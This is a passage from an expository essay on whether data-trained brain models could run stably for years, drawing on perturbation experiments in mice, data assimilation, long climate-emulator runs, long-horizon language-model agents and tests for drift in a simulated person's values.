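The nearest equivalent to querying the expert in DAgger is to briefly force a living brain into an unusual state and record what happens next.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did this in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. They filmed neurons there while mice with their heads held still watched other mice fight. A model they fitted to this activity had a slow direction, which they think represents the intensity of an aggressive state, and a fast one, along which deviations should soon fade. After removing the fighting mice, they used light to activate the five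 neurons that contributed most to one of the directions, in 2-second pulses with 20 seconds between them.

In eight mice, the effects of pulses along the slow direction added up. Activity fell only part of the way back after each pulse, so the next one started from a higher level, until the effect saturated after the third. In seven mice that received pulses along the fast direction, activity decayed to baseline between pulses. When the experimenters moved the activity along the slow direction and then pushed it sideways, it returned to the new position, not the original one. Activating randomly chosen neurons had neither effect.

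The experiment found a nearly neutral direction and a contracting one in a living brain, both of which the model had identified from passive recordings. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar success in female mice. Researchers briefly silenced the network, and a model fitted only to undisturbed activity predicted how the network's activity would return.

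Passive recordings are not always enough to show how a circuit is wired. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) built two artificial circuits of 500 neurons in two areas, A and B. In the first circuit, A sends signals to B but receives none back. In the second, signals run both ways. The two circuits behave almost identically when undisturbed. They fitted networks to 1,000 undisturbed trials from each circuit, then switched area B on or off, a change that was not in the training data. The table gives the mismatch between simulated and true activity in area A, where lower is better.

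| Fitted network | Circuit 1, undisturbed | Circuit 1, disturbed | Circuit 2, undisturbed | Circuit 2, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| With biological constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, but any neuron may both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |

The generic network fitted the undisturbed trials best and failed on the disturbed ones. Switching off area B turned every one of the network's trials into a strong response in area A, although B has no influence on A in the first circuit. The same reversal between undisturbed and disturbed trials appeared in recordings from mice. The most useful constraints were that each neuron either excites or inhibits others, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. These constraints supplied knowledge that the passive data lacked, much as an extra trajectory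 that started off the cycle did for the two-variable system in the training experiments.

*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) points out that the terms describing how an input changes the dynamics are multiplied by the input, so they vanish from data recorded without input. In the paper's simulation, a model pretrained on other simulated people's responses to controlled inputs needed only two to five measurements from a new person to predict that person's responses far better than a model pretrained on passive data. With more measurements, a model of the correct form did about as well without pretraining. But the measurements were exact readings of how the person's state was changing, which no electrode provides.

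### Choosing what to stimulate

Stimulation time is limited, so it matters which disturbances a model learns the most from. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of 500 to 700 neurons in the motor cortex of mice. Each 25-minute recording contained about 2,000 trials. In each trial, light activated one of 100 preset groups of 10 to 20 neurons for 150 milliseconds, and a microscope filmed the response for the next 600 milliseconds.

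Their algorithm fits a model to the trials so far and estimates which patterns of stimulation affect the population most. It uses half of the next trials for those patterns and spreads the other half over all directions, in case the estimate is wrong. In some tests it needed half as many trials as random selection to reach a given accuracy, and in the worst case it did no better than random. The group tested it by choosing the order in which to fit a model to existing trials. A live experiment could choose from far more than 100 patterns.

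The algorithm looks for stimulations that reveal the connections between neurons, while DAgger would push the brain into the states where the model's rollouts go wrong. Pushing the brain into those states requires control over the whole population's state. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes even the easier task of moving a population in patterns that resemble its natural activity as an emerging challenge.

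In the two-state system that Tolle and colleagues simulated, a flexible model's recovery of the hidden dynamics rose from near chance without interventions to almost perfect with about 600. The model learned more from pulses of varying strength than from pulses of one strength, and irregular timing helped somewhat. Their score for how well the model reconstructed the data stayed near its maximum even when the model's dynamics were wrong, but the errors showed up in rollout accuracy.

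Tolle and colleagues also tested their method on recordings from a patient with epilepsy who had 99 electrode contacts in the brain. Doctors had sent single electrical pulses through 50 sites, and the model predicted the response to each pulse from only the activity before it. At a site left out of training, its predictions correlated with the recorded response at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for a linear model. This test used 10 trials at one site, 3.5 millimeters from the nearest site in the training data. Tolle and colleagues point out that their theory guarantees nothing beyond the stimulation patterns and states covered by the training data.

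In people, those states will remain few. Activating chosen cells with light requires genes for light-sensitive proteins, and the mouse experiments also require a microscope's view into the brain. Electrodes are implanted in human brains for medical reasons, and a pulse affects the tissue around a contact rather than chosen neurons. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, call the usual search for effective stimulation sites labor-intensive and potentially harmful. They could predict the effects of stimulation in one monkey from its spontaneous activity alone, which would reduce the need for trial and error.

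A faulty rollout can reach states that no doctor would induce on purpose, such as runaway excitation, which would be a seizure in a living brain. Measuring responses that last seconds also gives little information about recoveries that take days, so even a complete map of those responses would not show how long a particular person stays angry after a quarrel.

### Resetting the model to a living person

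Weather forecasters keep their simulations on course by correcting them with new observations, a method called data assimilation. For a brain model, the simplest version is

corrected state = (1 − K) · predicted state + K · measured state

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy. Generalized teacher forcing uses the same formula during training, but here the correction continues while the model is in use. Habibi Bina, Baghernezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Digital Twins*, name the Kalman filter, which calculates K from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the measurement, as a standard tool for this.

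Muzy (2026), in *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins*, classifies brain models by whether their state persists and what can change it. Most models start over with each run and learn from data only before the run. Muzy uses the term "executable digital twin" only for a model that keeps its state and is continually corrected by incoming measurements.

The measurements have to arrive often. With L = 1.05 and a bias of 0.01 per step, a model that starts from an exact state stays within an error of 0.1 for only eight steps, or 0.4 seconds. An fMRI scanner, which takes an image every second or two, would be too slow for that model. Implanted electrodes are fast enough, but their measurements correct only the model's values for the recorded neurons, and the model has to infer the activity of the rest. The model also needs regular refitting. Habibi Bina and colleagues list frequent recalibration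 among the main problems of brain–computer interfaces, because the brain changes and its signals differ from one session to the next.

Relying on measurements for correction limits what the model can be used for, even if the measurements are perfect. They arrive in real time, so a corrected model can't run ahead of the person, and any stretch it simulates in advance is an ordinary rollout. The model must also receive the same experiences as the person. If it has spent a month in a separate virtual world, resetting it to the person's current activity would replace the effects of that month with those of the person's month. Data assimilation can therefore correct a model that monitors a patient, but not a simulated person who leads a separate life.

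### Stopping when the model no longer knows

A model that cannot correct itself could at least stop when its predictions differ from those of alternative models that fit the recordings equally well, as Goel and colleagues propose for policies. The number of alternatives needed doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the modeler accepts stopping too late in 5% of runs, 20 alternatives are enough.

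For random policies, such as a model that samples spikes, a single disagreement means little. Goel and colleagues instead add up the differences between the policies' probabilities and stop the rollout when the total exceeds a budget. If the budget were 0.1 and two models differed by 0.0001 at every step, the rollout would stop after 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, although no single step looked wrong. For it to last an hour within the same budget, the difference at each step would have to be about 70 times smaller.

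While the person is alive, researchers could collect some of the expert records that the method's guarantee requires by recording the person in the virtual world where the simulation will run. After a stop, they could also put the person in the situation that caused it and record what follows. That recording would be an imperfect correction, because the person's recent past would differ from the simulation's.

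After the person dies, there is no brain activity to reset the model to and no brain to stimulate. Disturbances recorded during life would still be useful, but only for the states that someone tested. A simulated world could still supply input, and disagreement among models that fit the person's recordings equally well could still trigger a pause. Whoever runs the simulation could then end it or continue with one of those models.

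## From hours to years

At 50 milliseconds per step, simulating an hour of brain activity takes 72,000 predictions in a row, and simulating a year takes about 631 million. The longest rollouts in the mouse spike benchmark had 20 steps. Failures would have to be very rare at each step for a model to run for an hour or a year.

### The step budget

Assume that a rollout has the same small chance h of escaping into unrealistic activity at every step. The probability that it is still realistic after T steps is

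survival = (1 − h)^T ≈ e^(−hT)

For a 90% chance of survival, hT can be at most 0.105. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-neuron model with the longest estimated average escape time, 45,000 seconds, among those that Gerhard and colleagues saw escape.

| Length of run | Steps | Largest h for 90% survival | Survival with an average escape time of 45,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
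| One hour | 72,000 | 1.5 in a million | 92% |
| One day | 1.7 million | 6 in a hundred million | 15% |
| One week | 12 million | 9 in a billion | about 1 in 700,000 |
| One year | 631 million | 1.7 in ten billion | about 10⁻³⁰⁵ |
| Eighty years | 50 billion | 2 in a trillion | effectively zero |

That model is stable enough for an hour-long run but would almost certainly fail within a year. Even a model a thousand times as stable would have only a 50% chance of lasting a year.

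To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of year-long runs survive, a tester needs 29 year-long runs with no escapes. This is computationally feasible, since at the speeds Minnick and colleagues measured for their networks, one graphics card would take between four days and seven weeks to complete 512 year-long rollouts in parallel.

Three-week rollouts can replace year-long ones only if h stays constant, even though 512 of them also add up to 29 simulated years. h can rise if something in the simulation slowly builds up, such as a constant bias along a neutral direction. A bias of one billionth of a standard deviation per step shifts the state by 0.04 standard deviations in three weeks and by 0.63 in a year. All 512 short runs could therefore pass even if every year-long run would fail.

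### Escapes that end

The survival formula treats an escape as the end of the run. If the model can return to normal, a better measure is the share of time its activity is realistic. Suppose it escapes after 45,000 seconds on average and each escape lasts 10 seconds. It will then escape about 700 times a year, so it has essentially no chance of a year without an escape. Those escapes will total just under two hours, and its activity will be realistic 99.98% of the time.

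In some of the neurons that Gerhard and colleagues simulated, each spike first strongly inhibited the neuron and then excited it, or the other way round. The theory predicted permanent runaway firing, but these neurons fired in short bursts at the maximum rate and returned to a low rate after each one. The researchers still regard this firing pattern as unrealistic.

Returning to normal firing rates also doesn't restore what the simulation was doing before. If a model's only memory is a half-second window, half a second of runaway firing overwrites the whole window. The simulated person would lose track of what they were thinking or doing every 12 or 13 hours, even though the firing rates looked fine almost all the time.

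A modeler can build the return into the network. Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, did this for a model that generates each next state at random from a learned distribution. They define the state's energy as the sum of its squared values and design the network so that some of its terms only move energy around, one always removes it, and one can add only a limited amount. This gives

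expected energy after the next step ≤ e^(−γ) · energy now + c

where γ is a damping rate the modeler chooses and c is a constant. With γ = 1, the value they found to work well in general, each step removes about 63% of a very large energy on average. They prove that the model then settles into a single long-run distribution from any starting state. The proof covers an idealized version of the model that generates each state in continuous time, and it doesn't show that the distribution is the right one.

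The guarantee has the same drawback as a network that contracts everywhere, which is that the simulation eventually loses information about where it started. A run that begins just after a bereavement and one that begins on an ordinary day would end up statistically the same. The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens.

Simulating many neurons makes escapes more frequent. If 1,000 neurons escape independently, each after 45,000 seconds on average, the first escape comes after about 45 seconds, and the chance that none escapes within an hour is around 10⁻³⁵. If each escape lasts 10 seconds, at least one neuron is running away about 20% of the time. The effect on the network depends on its connections, because a runaway neuron's neighbors may silence it through inhibition, or it may make them run away too.

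### A thousand years of simulated weather

Climate science provides the best evidence that a model trained on short steps can run for a very long time. A climate emulator is a neural network trained on past weather, or on the output of a physics-based climate model, to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead. It then runs on its own output for years or centuries.

In *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation*, Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an emulator called DLESyM for 1,000 simulated years. The run took 730,000 consecutive predictions of the atmosphere and less than 12 hours of computing. Average temperatures barely drifted, the seasons in the last five years looked like those in the first five, and sharply defined storms still formed in the simulated year 3016. The group had trained the atmospheric part only to minimize squared error over 24 hours, and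 nothing in the model is random. The emulator has flaws, such as a typhoon season that peaks about a month early, but they did not make the simulation collapse.

Earlier networks that forecast the weather well for about ten days often failed in longer runs, where their output became too smooth, physically unrealistic or unstable. Zhou, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems*, attribute this partly to the training loss. Squared error depends mostly on the large weather patterns, so a network learns fine detail poorly, and errors in the fine detail later spread to the large patterns. Networks that randomly sample each next state tend to be more stable, possibly because the added noise keeps restoring the fine detail.

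Zhou and colleagues trained four such networks on six-hour steps from a physics-based climate model and ran them for 100 simulated years, or 146,095 steps. All four remained stable, and three reproduced even rare extremes well, though the networks occasionally produced negative rainfall. *Exploring Design Choices for Autoregressive Deep Learning Climate Models*, a 2025 study, varied the number of rollout steps in training, the size of the network and the set of variables it predicted, and found configurations that remained stable for ten years.

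DLESyM's thousand-year run took 730,000 predictions, which at 50 milliseconds per step would cover only about ten hours of brain activity. Comparing how quickly the two systems become unpredictable gives a similar answer. The exact state of the atmosphere is unpredictable after about two weeks, and a thousand years contain 26,000 two-week periods. Lu and colleagues found that forecasts of the mouse cortex stop being informative after about 1.5 seconds, and 26,000 periods of that length last 11 hours. Simulating a year of brain activity would take as many steps as simulating 860,000 years of weather with DLESyM.

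A single unbroken run also doesn't prove much about h. With no failure in 730,000 steps, h could still be as high as 4 in a million at 95% confidence. The group also ran twelve 100-year simulations, which lowers the limit to 1.9 in a million. A brain model with 50-millisecond steps would need an h slightly below that to have a 90% chance of surviving one hour. The true value may be far lower, but nobody has run an emulator for long enough to tell.

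### Conditions outside the training data

DLESyM's simulated climate has no rising greenhouse gases, so its long-run averages should stay constant. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) points out that emulators can run for a long time on systems like this, whose statistics don't change, but eventually diverge on any sufficiently hard problem.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models on the years 1979 to 2024. Each model simulated the atmosphere from recorded sea temperatures. The developers trained the models on data up to 2014 (mid-2016 in one case), leaving later years as a test. Most had smaller average errors than the physics-based model used for comparison, though some underestimated the warming. When the researchers raised the sea temperature everywhere by 2 and 4 degrees, conditions absent from the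 models' training data, the models' predictions diverged from one another.

The rules of the comparison excluded carbon dioxide from the models' input. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, and earlier models had used it as a clock to memorize when particular events happened, such as strong El Niños. Similarly, if a signal in a brain recording drifts steadily, for instance because the electrodes slowly move, a model could use the drift to memorize when things happened during the session. That would not help it predict activity beyond the end of the recording.

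A test can also keep the inputs within the range seen in training and change only their pattern. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulated stable climate. They then gave it the winds, heat and sunlight of a simulated climate from 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The emulator reproduced the large-scale pattern of changes near the surface but underestimated their size. It missed the slow changes in the deep ocean, which arise from the ocean's internal dynamics. Further training that reduced the average error did not reliably improve the emulator's response to the new conditions.

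Slow quantities are easy to neglect because they barely change in one step and contribute almost nothing to the loss. Subel and Zanna therefore gave more weight to the variables with the smallest errors, which reduced the emulator's average bias but did little to improve its response to the new climate. In a brain model, synaptic strengths would be the slow quantities, as the deep ocean is in the emulator, with the added difficulty that no recording measures them directly.

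Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, conclude that a long stable run does not show that an emulator will respond reliably to conditions absent from its training data. A simulated person would often face such conditions. Within a year, a person may move to another city, fall ill or lose a friend, and a two-hour recording is unlikely to include any of these.

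### Right statistics from a wrong model

A model can match long-run statistics and still be wrong about how the system responds to a push. Take two models of a quantity that fluctuates around zero:

model A: next value = 0.9 · current value + random noise with variance 0.19

model B: next value = 0.99 · current value + random noise with variance 0.0199

Models A and B both produce normally distributed values with a variance of 1, so over a long run their histograms are identical. If something adds 0.1 at every step, model A's average rises by 1 and model B's by 10. Comparing successive values would reveal the difference, because a deviation halves in about 7 steps in model A and 69 in model B. But that check can fail too. The two artificial circuits of Sourmpis and colleagues have different wiring but behave almost identically until someone disturbs them.

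Massy and colleagues found the same problem in learned models. They used the Lorenz-96 system, a standard toy model of the atmosphere, and hid 360 of its 396 variables from the models. Their own model and a diffusion model, a common type of generative network, both reproduced the long-run distribution of the 36 visible variables. They then applied a steady push five times as large as the normal fluctuations. Their model responded accurately, while the diffusion model's response was unrealistically large. Of the diffusion models they trained, the largest had the lowest error on held-out data, yet its rollouts diverged.

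In a simpler version with no hidden variables, they tried a simple repair that rescales the state to its usual energy at each step. The repaired model stayed stable for a million steps with the right distribution, but it responded wrongly to a push because a real push changes the energy, which the rescaling prevents. Normalizing firing rates at every step would stabilize a brain model in the same way, and could cause the same error.

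Even a perfect model doesn't score perfectly on such tests. Capobianco, Chialva and Rotstein (2026), in *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, simulated a simplified neuron with noise 26 times from the same starting state and compared the histogram of one run with those of the other 25. The histograms were never close to identical on three standard distance measures, and the distances varied by 20 to 30% around their average. For a chaotic system with noise, some distances were near zero and others were more than twice the average, so a fixed threshold for a good match makes little sense.

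Their alternative is to run the candidate model many times and check whether the recording could plausibly be one of its runs. The test checks whether any bar of the recording's histogram would be an outlier among the model's runs, and then whether too many bars lie on the same side of the runs' median. They acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between different systems that produce the same patterns.

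Tests that follow activity over time are stricter. For simulated turbulence, *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (Yang and Xue, 2026) also compares how energy divides between large and small swirls and how fast the flow mixes. The mixing rate measures how quickly the flow stops depending on its past, which a histogram leaves out. Applied to a brain model, it could catch a rollout that has the right firing rates but switches between activity patterns too often.

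A statistical test can't check simulated activity over a period longer than the recording it is compared with. Two hours of recording can show whether the simulation resembles those two hours, which reflect the person's mood and alertness that day. A year-long rollout should match the range of activity over a year, but nobody has recorded a brain at single-cell resolution for anything close to that long.

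### What a climate emulator has that a brain model lacks

Much of the success of climate emulators depends on established physics. They usually train on a reanalysis, in which a physics-based weather model combines scattered measurements into a complete map of the atmosphere. Beucler and colleagues stress that AI weather models would get worse if the physics-based models did. Brain recordings can't be completed in this way, because no trusted model can supply the activity of unrecorded neurons.

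Physics also provides quantities that must balance. Google's NeuralGCM, one of the models in the comparison by Henn and colleagues, calculates rainfall from the water budget of each column of air and does not allow negative values. Such budgets can expose errors that would otherwise build up unnoticed. A brain modeler can forbid negative spike counts and cap firing rates, but there is no known quantity that recorded brain activity must conserve.

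Outside conditions also keep the simulated atmosphere on course. In the comparison by Henn and colleagues, every model received solar input and recorded sea temperatures, which indicate the season and whether an El Niño is under way. One of the models, cBottle, generates each moment's weather separately from such inputs, so its errors cannot compound. DLESyM's thousand-year simulation is the stronger result because the model simulates its own sea temperatures. A model simulating a person's future brain activity has no recorded input for that period.

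The amount of data may matter less than the range of conditions it covers. According to *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026), developers can train an emulator called LUCIE on as little as two years of weather. At one map every six hours, that is about 2,900 maps, far fewer than the 144,000 bins in a two-hour spike recording. But the two years include every season twice, while the recording is too short to include a night's sleep. Several weeks of continuous recording from one brain might therefore help a long rollout more than the same number of hours spread over many short sessions.

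Climate models also handle slow and fast processes separately. DLESyM updates its ocean every four days and its atmosphere every 12 hours. A brain model that updated everything every 50 milliseconds would lose slow changes to rounding. Single-precision numbers lose any change smaller than about 6 parts in 100 million. A synaptic strength that doubles over a year grows by only about 1.6 parts in a billion per step, so the computer would round every update to zero and the synapse would never change. A separate, slower update would avoid this, but the modeler would have to know the rule for the slow change, and short recordings barely show that change.

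Finally, a brain model that runs for years has to drift in the way the person would have, because people learn, age and change their habits. A climate model succeeds if its climate doesn't drift, but a brain model would fail if the person stayed exactly the same for ten years. There is no recording of how the person would have changed to train on.

### Language models that work for a day

Language models also run on their own output, adding one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and their runs have become much longer. Early models such as GPT-2, from 2019, could write a few coherent paragraphs but then tended to wander off the subject. They often repeated the same phrase endlessly if the program always picked the most probable token. By late 2026, the best models can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. At 50 tokens per second, eight hours of uninterrupted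 writing would take 1.4 million steps, about the same number as simulating 20 hours of brain activity.

Some of this progress came from next-token training alone. Larger models that train on more text and process more of it at once stay coherent for many pages, which gives some reason to hope that more recordings will do the same for brain models. But brain models have far less data. Language models train on trillions of tokens from millions of writers, while the largest fMRI datasets contain about 80 hours per person.

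Developers added reinforcement learning to get from pages of text to a day's work. The model attempts a whole task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As in DAgger, the model trains on situations that its own mistakes have created, but it learns from a score instead of an expert's answers. Programming tasks are often easy to score because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but no test can score whether a simulated person did what the real one would have done.

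Tools also bring in outside information. A programming agent reads files, runs its code and sees the error messages, so its run is closer to a simulation with regular correction than to a free rollout. If it misremembers the name of a function, the program crashes and the agent fixes the name. Its files also preserve the work when the text outgrows the model's context window and the agent has to continue from a summary.

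The survival formula shows how much such corrections can help. An agent that takes 500 actions, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake in each, succeeds less than 1% of the time if every mistake ruins the task. If it makes mistakes at the same rate but notices and repairs 99 of every 100, it succeeds 95% of the time.

Developers combine these methods in the same models, so it is hard to separate their effects exactly. Next-token training probably accounts for most of the knowledge and fluency, and the later methods for most of the ability to stay on a task for hours. But success on these tasks is a looser standard than a brain model would have to meet, because many different programs pass the same tests, and an agent can finish the job after drifting from part of what its user wanted.

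Language models may also have learned something about recovering from errors, because their training text contains many examples of people noticing mistakes, apologizing and starting again. Brain recordings include people making and correcting slips in the scanner, but they contain no examples of recovery from the errors that only a simulation makes.

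## Whether values would stay the same

After a year, a simulated person might still speak sensibly and recognize old friends, yet no longer return a lost wallet or forgive a late repayment. A long run could end in four ways:

| Outcome | Firing statistics | Choices | New lasting memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible breakdown | wrong | meaningless | none |
| Slide toward an average person | normal | move toward what most people would do | possible |
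| Slow drift | normal | move away from the person's in an arbitrary direction | possible |
| Frozen model | normal | stay close to the person's | none |

Anyone watching can see a breakdown, such as runaway excitation or an endless cycle, and stop the run. The other outcomes would pass every check on firing rates and correlations.

A frozen model's parameters never change, and its only memory is its context window. The person's inclinations stay in the parameters, but whatever happens to the simulated person disappears once it leaves the window, much as in severe amnesia. The next-step models built so far are close to this.

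### How little a choice counts in training

Suppose a person responds patiently to a rude stranger 95% of the time, and the model gives patience a probability of only 50%. The extra log loss from this error is, on average,

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49

per encounter. It doesn't matter how many neurons take part in the decision. Once the first few bins show which way the person has gone, the context window contains the answer, and the model can predict the rest of the response.

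A neuron that fires 0.2 times per bin adds about 0.52 to the Poisson loss in every bin, even under a perfect model. Over an hour, a thousand such neurons add about 38 million. If the person whose brain was recorded meets one rude stranger an hour, a model that gets their patience badly wrong adds only about 0.5 to that total, or one part in 76 million. Predicting ordinary firing a hundredth of a percent better would lower the loss about 7,600 times as much as correcting that error, so training does almost nothing to make the model get the patience right.

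Detecting subtler differences takes a lot of data. To tell someone who is patient 95% of the time from someone who is patient 85% of the time, with odds of 20 to 1, a researcher needs about 59 encounters that test patience. At one an hour, that would take almost three quarters of an 80-hour recording. The choices that reveal most about a person, such as whether to report a friend's crime, may never come up in a scanner.

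### Sliding toward the average

When a person's own recordings aren't enough to determine a prediction, a model pretrained on many people falls back on what the others did. This is a sensible guess and lowers the loss, but in a rollout the guess becomes part of the model's input and can push later predictions further toward the others.

Suppose a model's window holds the person's last 20 encounters with strangers. The model gives equal weight to those 20 choices and to the average of other people, who are patient 60% of the time. While the window holds recorded choices, 95% of them patient, the model's probability of patience is 78%. As the model's own choices replace the recorded ones, this probability falls to about 66% on average after 20 choices, and it keeps approaching 60%. Each of the model's choices is one that a normal person might make.

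A modeler can stop the decline by storing what the recordings show about the person in fixed parameters instead of the window. The model then starts at 78% and stays there, so it is stable but inaccurate.

### Slow variables

Synaptic strengths, hormone levels and the brain's chemical signals influence how a person feels and makes decisions, and many of them change over days or months. Common antidepressants, which alter this chemistry, change how people process emotion, and losing a night of sleep impairs memory storage.

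A short recording shows these variables at practically one value. If a hormone level fluctuates around its average with a correlation time of about 30 days, it typically moves by only about 7% of its normal spread during a two-hour session. A model trained on that session can't learn how the person behaves at other levels, or what makes the level change. If the recording took place in a gloomy week, the model has the values the person had that week.

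The modeler can leave the slow variables fixed or add rules for how they change. Those rules would have to come from animal experiments, data from other people, or guesswork. A simulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone on long-term medication, recognizably the same person but with different emotional reactions and habits of learning.

Slow variables also lie along nearly neutral directions, since a quantity that quickly returned to its average could not store anything for months, so errors in them persist. If random errors shift a person's patience by 0.01 standard deviations each hour, too little for any test to detect, the shift grows to about 0.94 standard deviations over a year. If the errors all point the same way, it reaches one standard deviation after 100 hours.

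Long recordings of behavior could fill part of this gap. *Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality* proposes that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras for 14 hours a day over five years, at an estimated total cost of $1.4 million. That would yield about 25,550 hours per person, including quarrels, illnesses and changes of mind. The plan doesn't involve brain data, but a modeler could use the recordings to check whether a simulated person changes over the years as the real one did.

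### Neural codes that drift while behavior holds

In living brains, the link between particular neurons and particular behavior can change over time. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, tracked neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month while the mice ran through a virtual maze they had already learned. The mice performed steadily throughout. Within a single day, the relation between a neuron's firing and the task (for instance, firing at one place in the maze) was mostly stable. Over weeks it changed so much that different neurons carried the information about the task, although the statistics of the population's activity were similar every day.

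Neural activity is a poor place to look for value drift. A month into a faithful simulation, its firing patterns should no longer match the original recording, because the living brain's wouldn't either. A decoder that reads a person's preferences from particular neurons could therefore wrongly indicate that those preferences had changed.

The mice kept performing despite the drift, so the rest of the brain must have tolerated the changing code or adjusted to it. A model that reproduces the changing code but not the adjustment would gradually behave differently. A two-hour recording contains hardly any of this drift, and so hardly any evidence of how the brain handles it.

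### Repeating the same choices

Researchers could test directly whether values stay the same by giving the simulated person a fixed set of choices at intervals throughout the run. The real person would have answered the same set several times, days, months and years apart. The simulation would pass if its answers differed from the person's no more than the person's own answers differed from one another.

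A tester must be able to question a simulated person about their values without changing the run. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models by copying the model's context partway through a long session, questioning the copy and then deleting it, so the original session continues undisturbed. The same method would work for a simulated person who can hear and answer questions, and the tester could ask a hundred copies to estimate the probability of each choice. A living person can give only one answer at a time and may remember the question.

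Researchers have measured how much real people vary in some kinds of choice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six scenarios and asked in each whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, then asked again 6 to 8 days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the answers changed, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

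*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys of 579,114 people to study willingness to take risks. It estimated that reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was much higher when people described themselves than when they chose between gambles. *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* found that risk preferences estimated from choices were about equally stable in depressed and healthy people.

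*Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of schoolchildren with ratings of the same people 63 years later.

| What researchers measured | Time between measurements | Agreement (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | 6 to 8 days | 0.66 |
| Risk preference, from choices between gambles | between visits | 0.57 (healthy), 0.54 (depressed) |
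| Risk preference, self-described | estimated reliability | 0.61 |
| Risk preference, behavioral tasks | estimated reliability | 0.25 |
| Five personality traits | 3 years | 0.68 |
| Five personality traits | 6 years | 0.56 |
| Six personality characteristics | 63 years | −0.16 to 0.26 |

Most of these figures are correlations across a group. They measure whether people keep their rank, so they do not reflect changes that everyone shares. The medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, a large change, while its correlation was 0.50. A simulation of one person therefore needs to be compared with that person's own repeated answers.

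The test also has to be large. A person who reverses 14% of their choices from one week to the next would reverse more than 21 out of 100 only about 2% of the time. A tester needs about 230 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a simulation that reverses 20%, so six dilemmas would be far too few.

Gambling tasks have low reliability, which could be a problem for a test based on choices. Averaging many tasks normally reduces random error, but Bagaïni and colleagues found that different behavioral measures of risk correlate at only 0.20. These measures may not reflect the same trait, and if they don't, averaging them would hide drift in any one of them.

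The wording of questions about values also needs care. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews studies in which language models' answers to questionnaires changed with the prompt's language, the question order and the answer format. It also describes work in which 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes and showed fairly coherent preferences, more so in larger models. Pairwise choices in several wordings are therefore a safer test than a single questionnaire.

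The direction in which a simulation's answers change can reveal drift before the number of changes does. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned their participants a third time and found that changed answers mostly didn't last. People who had changed an answer between the first two sittings were more likely to change it again. Participants who reported changing their minds because they had thought over or discussed the scenarios accounted for only about a sixth of the changed answers. People's answers thus seem to vary around a stable point, at least over two weeks. A simulation whose answers kept moving the same way would be suspect even if it changed no more of them than the person does.

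The test becomes less useful over decades. In the 63-year comparison, only one of the six characteristics, stability of moods, showed a correlation clearly above zero. This is partly because teachers did the first ratings, while the participants and people who knew them did the later ones. But if a person can differ this much between ages 14 and 77, a simulation could pass the test after sixty years with almost any human personality.

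### Drift in language models

Language models also learn by imitation, and researchers can question them at any point in a long run. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found counterparts in these models to several of the ways a simulated person could lose their values.

Breakdowns are the easiest failures to recognize. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for over 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

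Language models also drift toward a default character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models departed from an assigned role within eight rounds of conversation, and others in which they eventually returned to their default way of responding. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The conversations started out similar, but each model ended up with its own characteristic style and content, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's style and content, some much more easily than others. For a simulated person, the equivalent default would probably be the average of the people in the training data.

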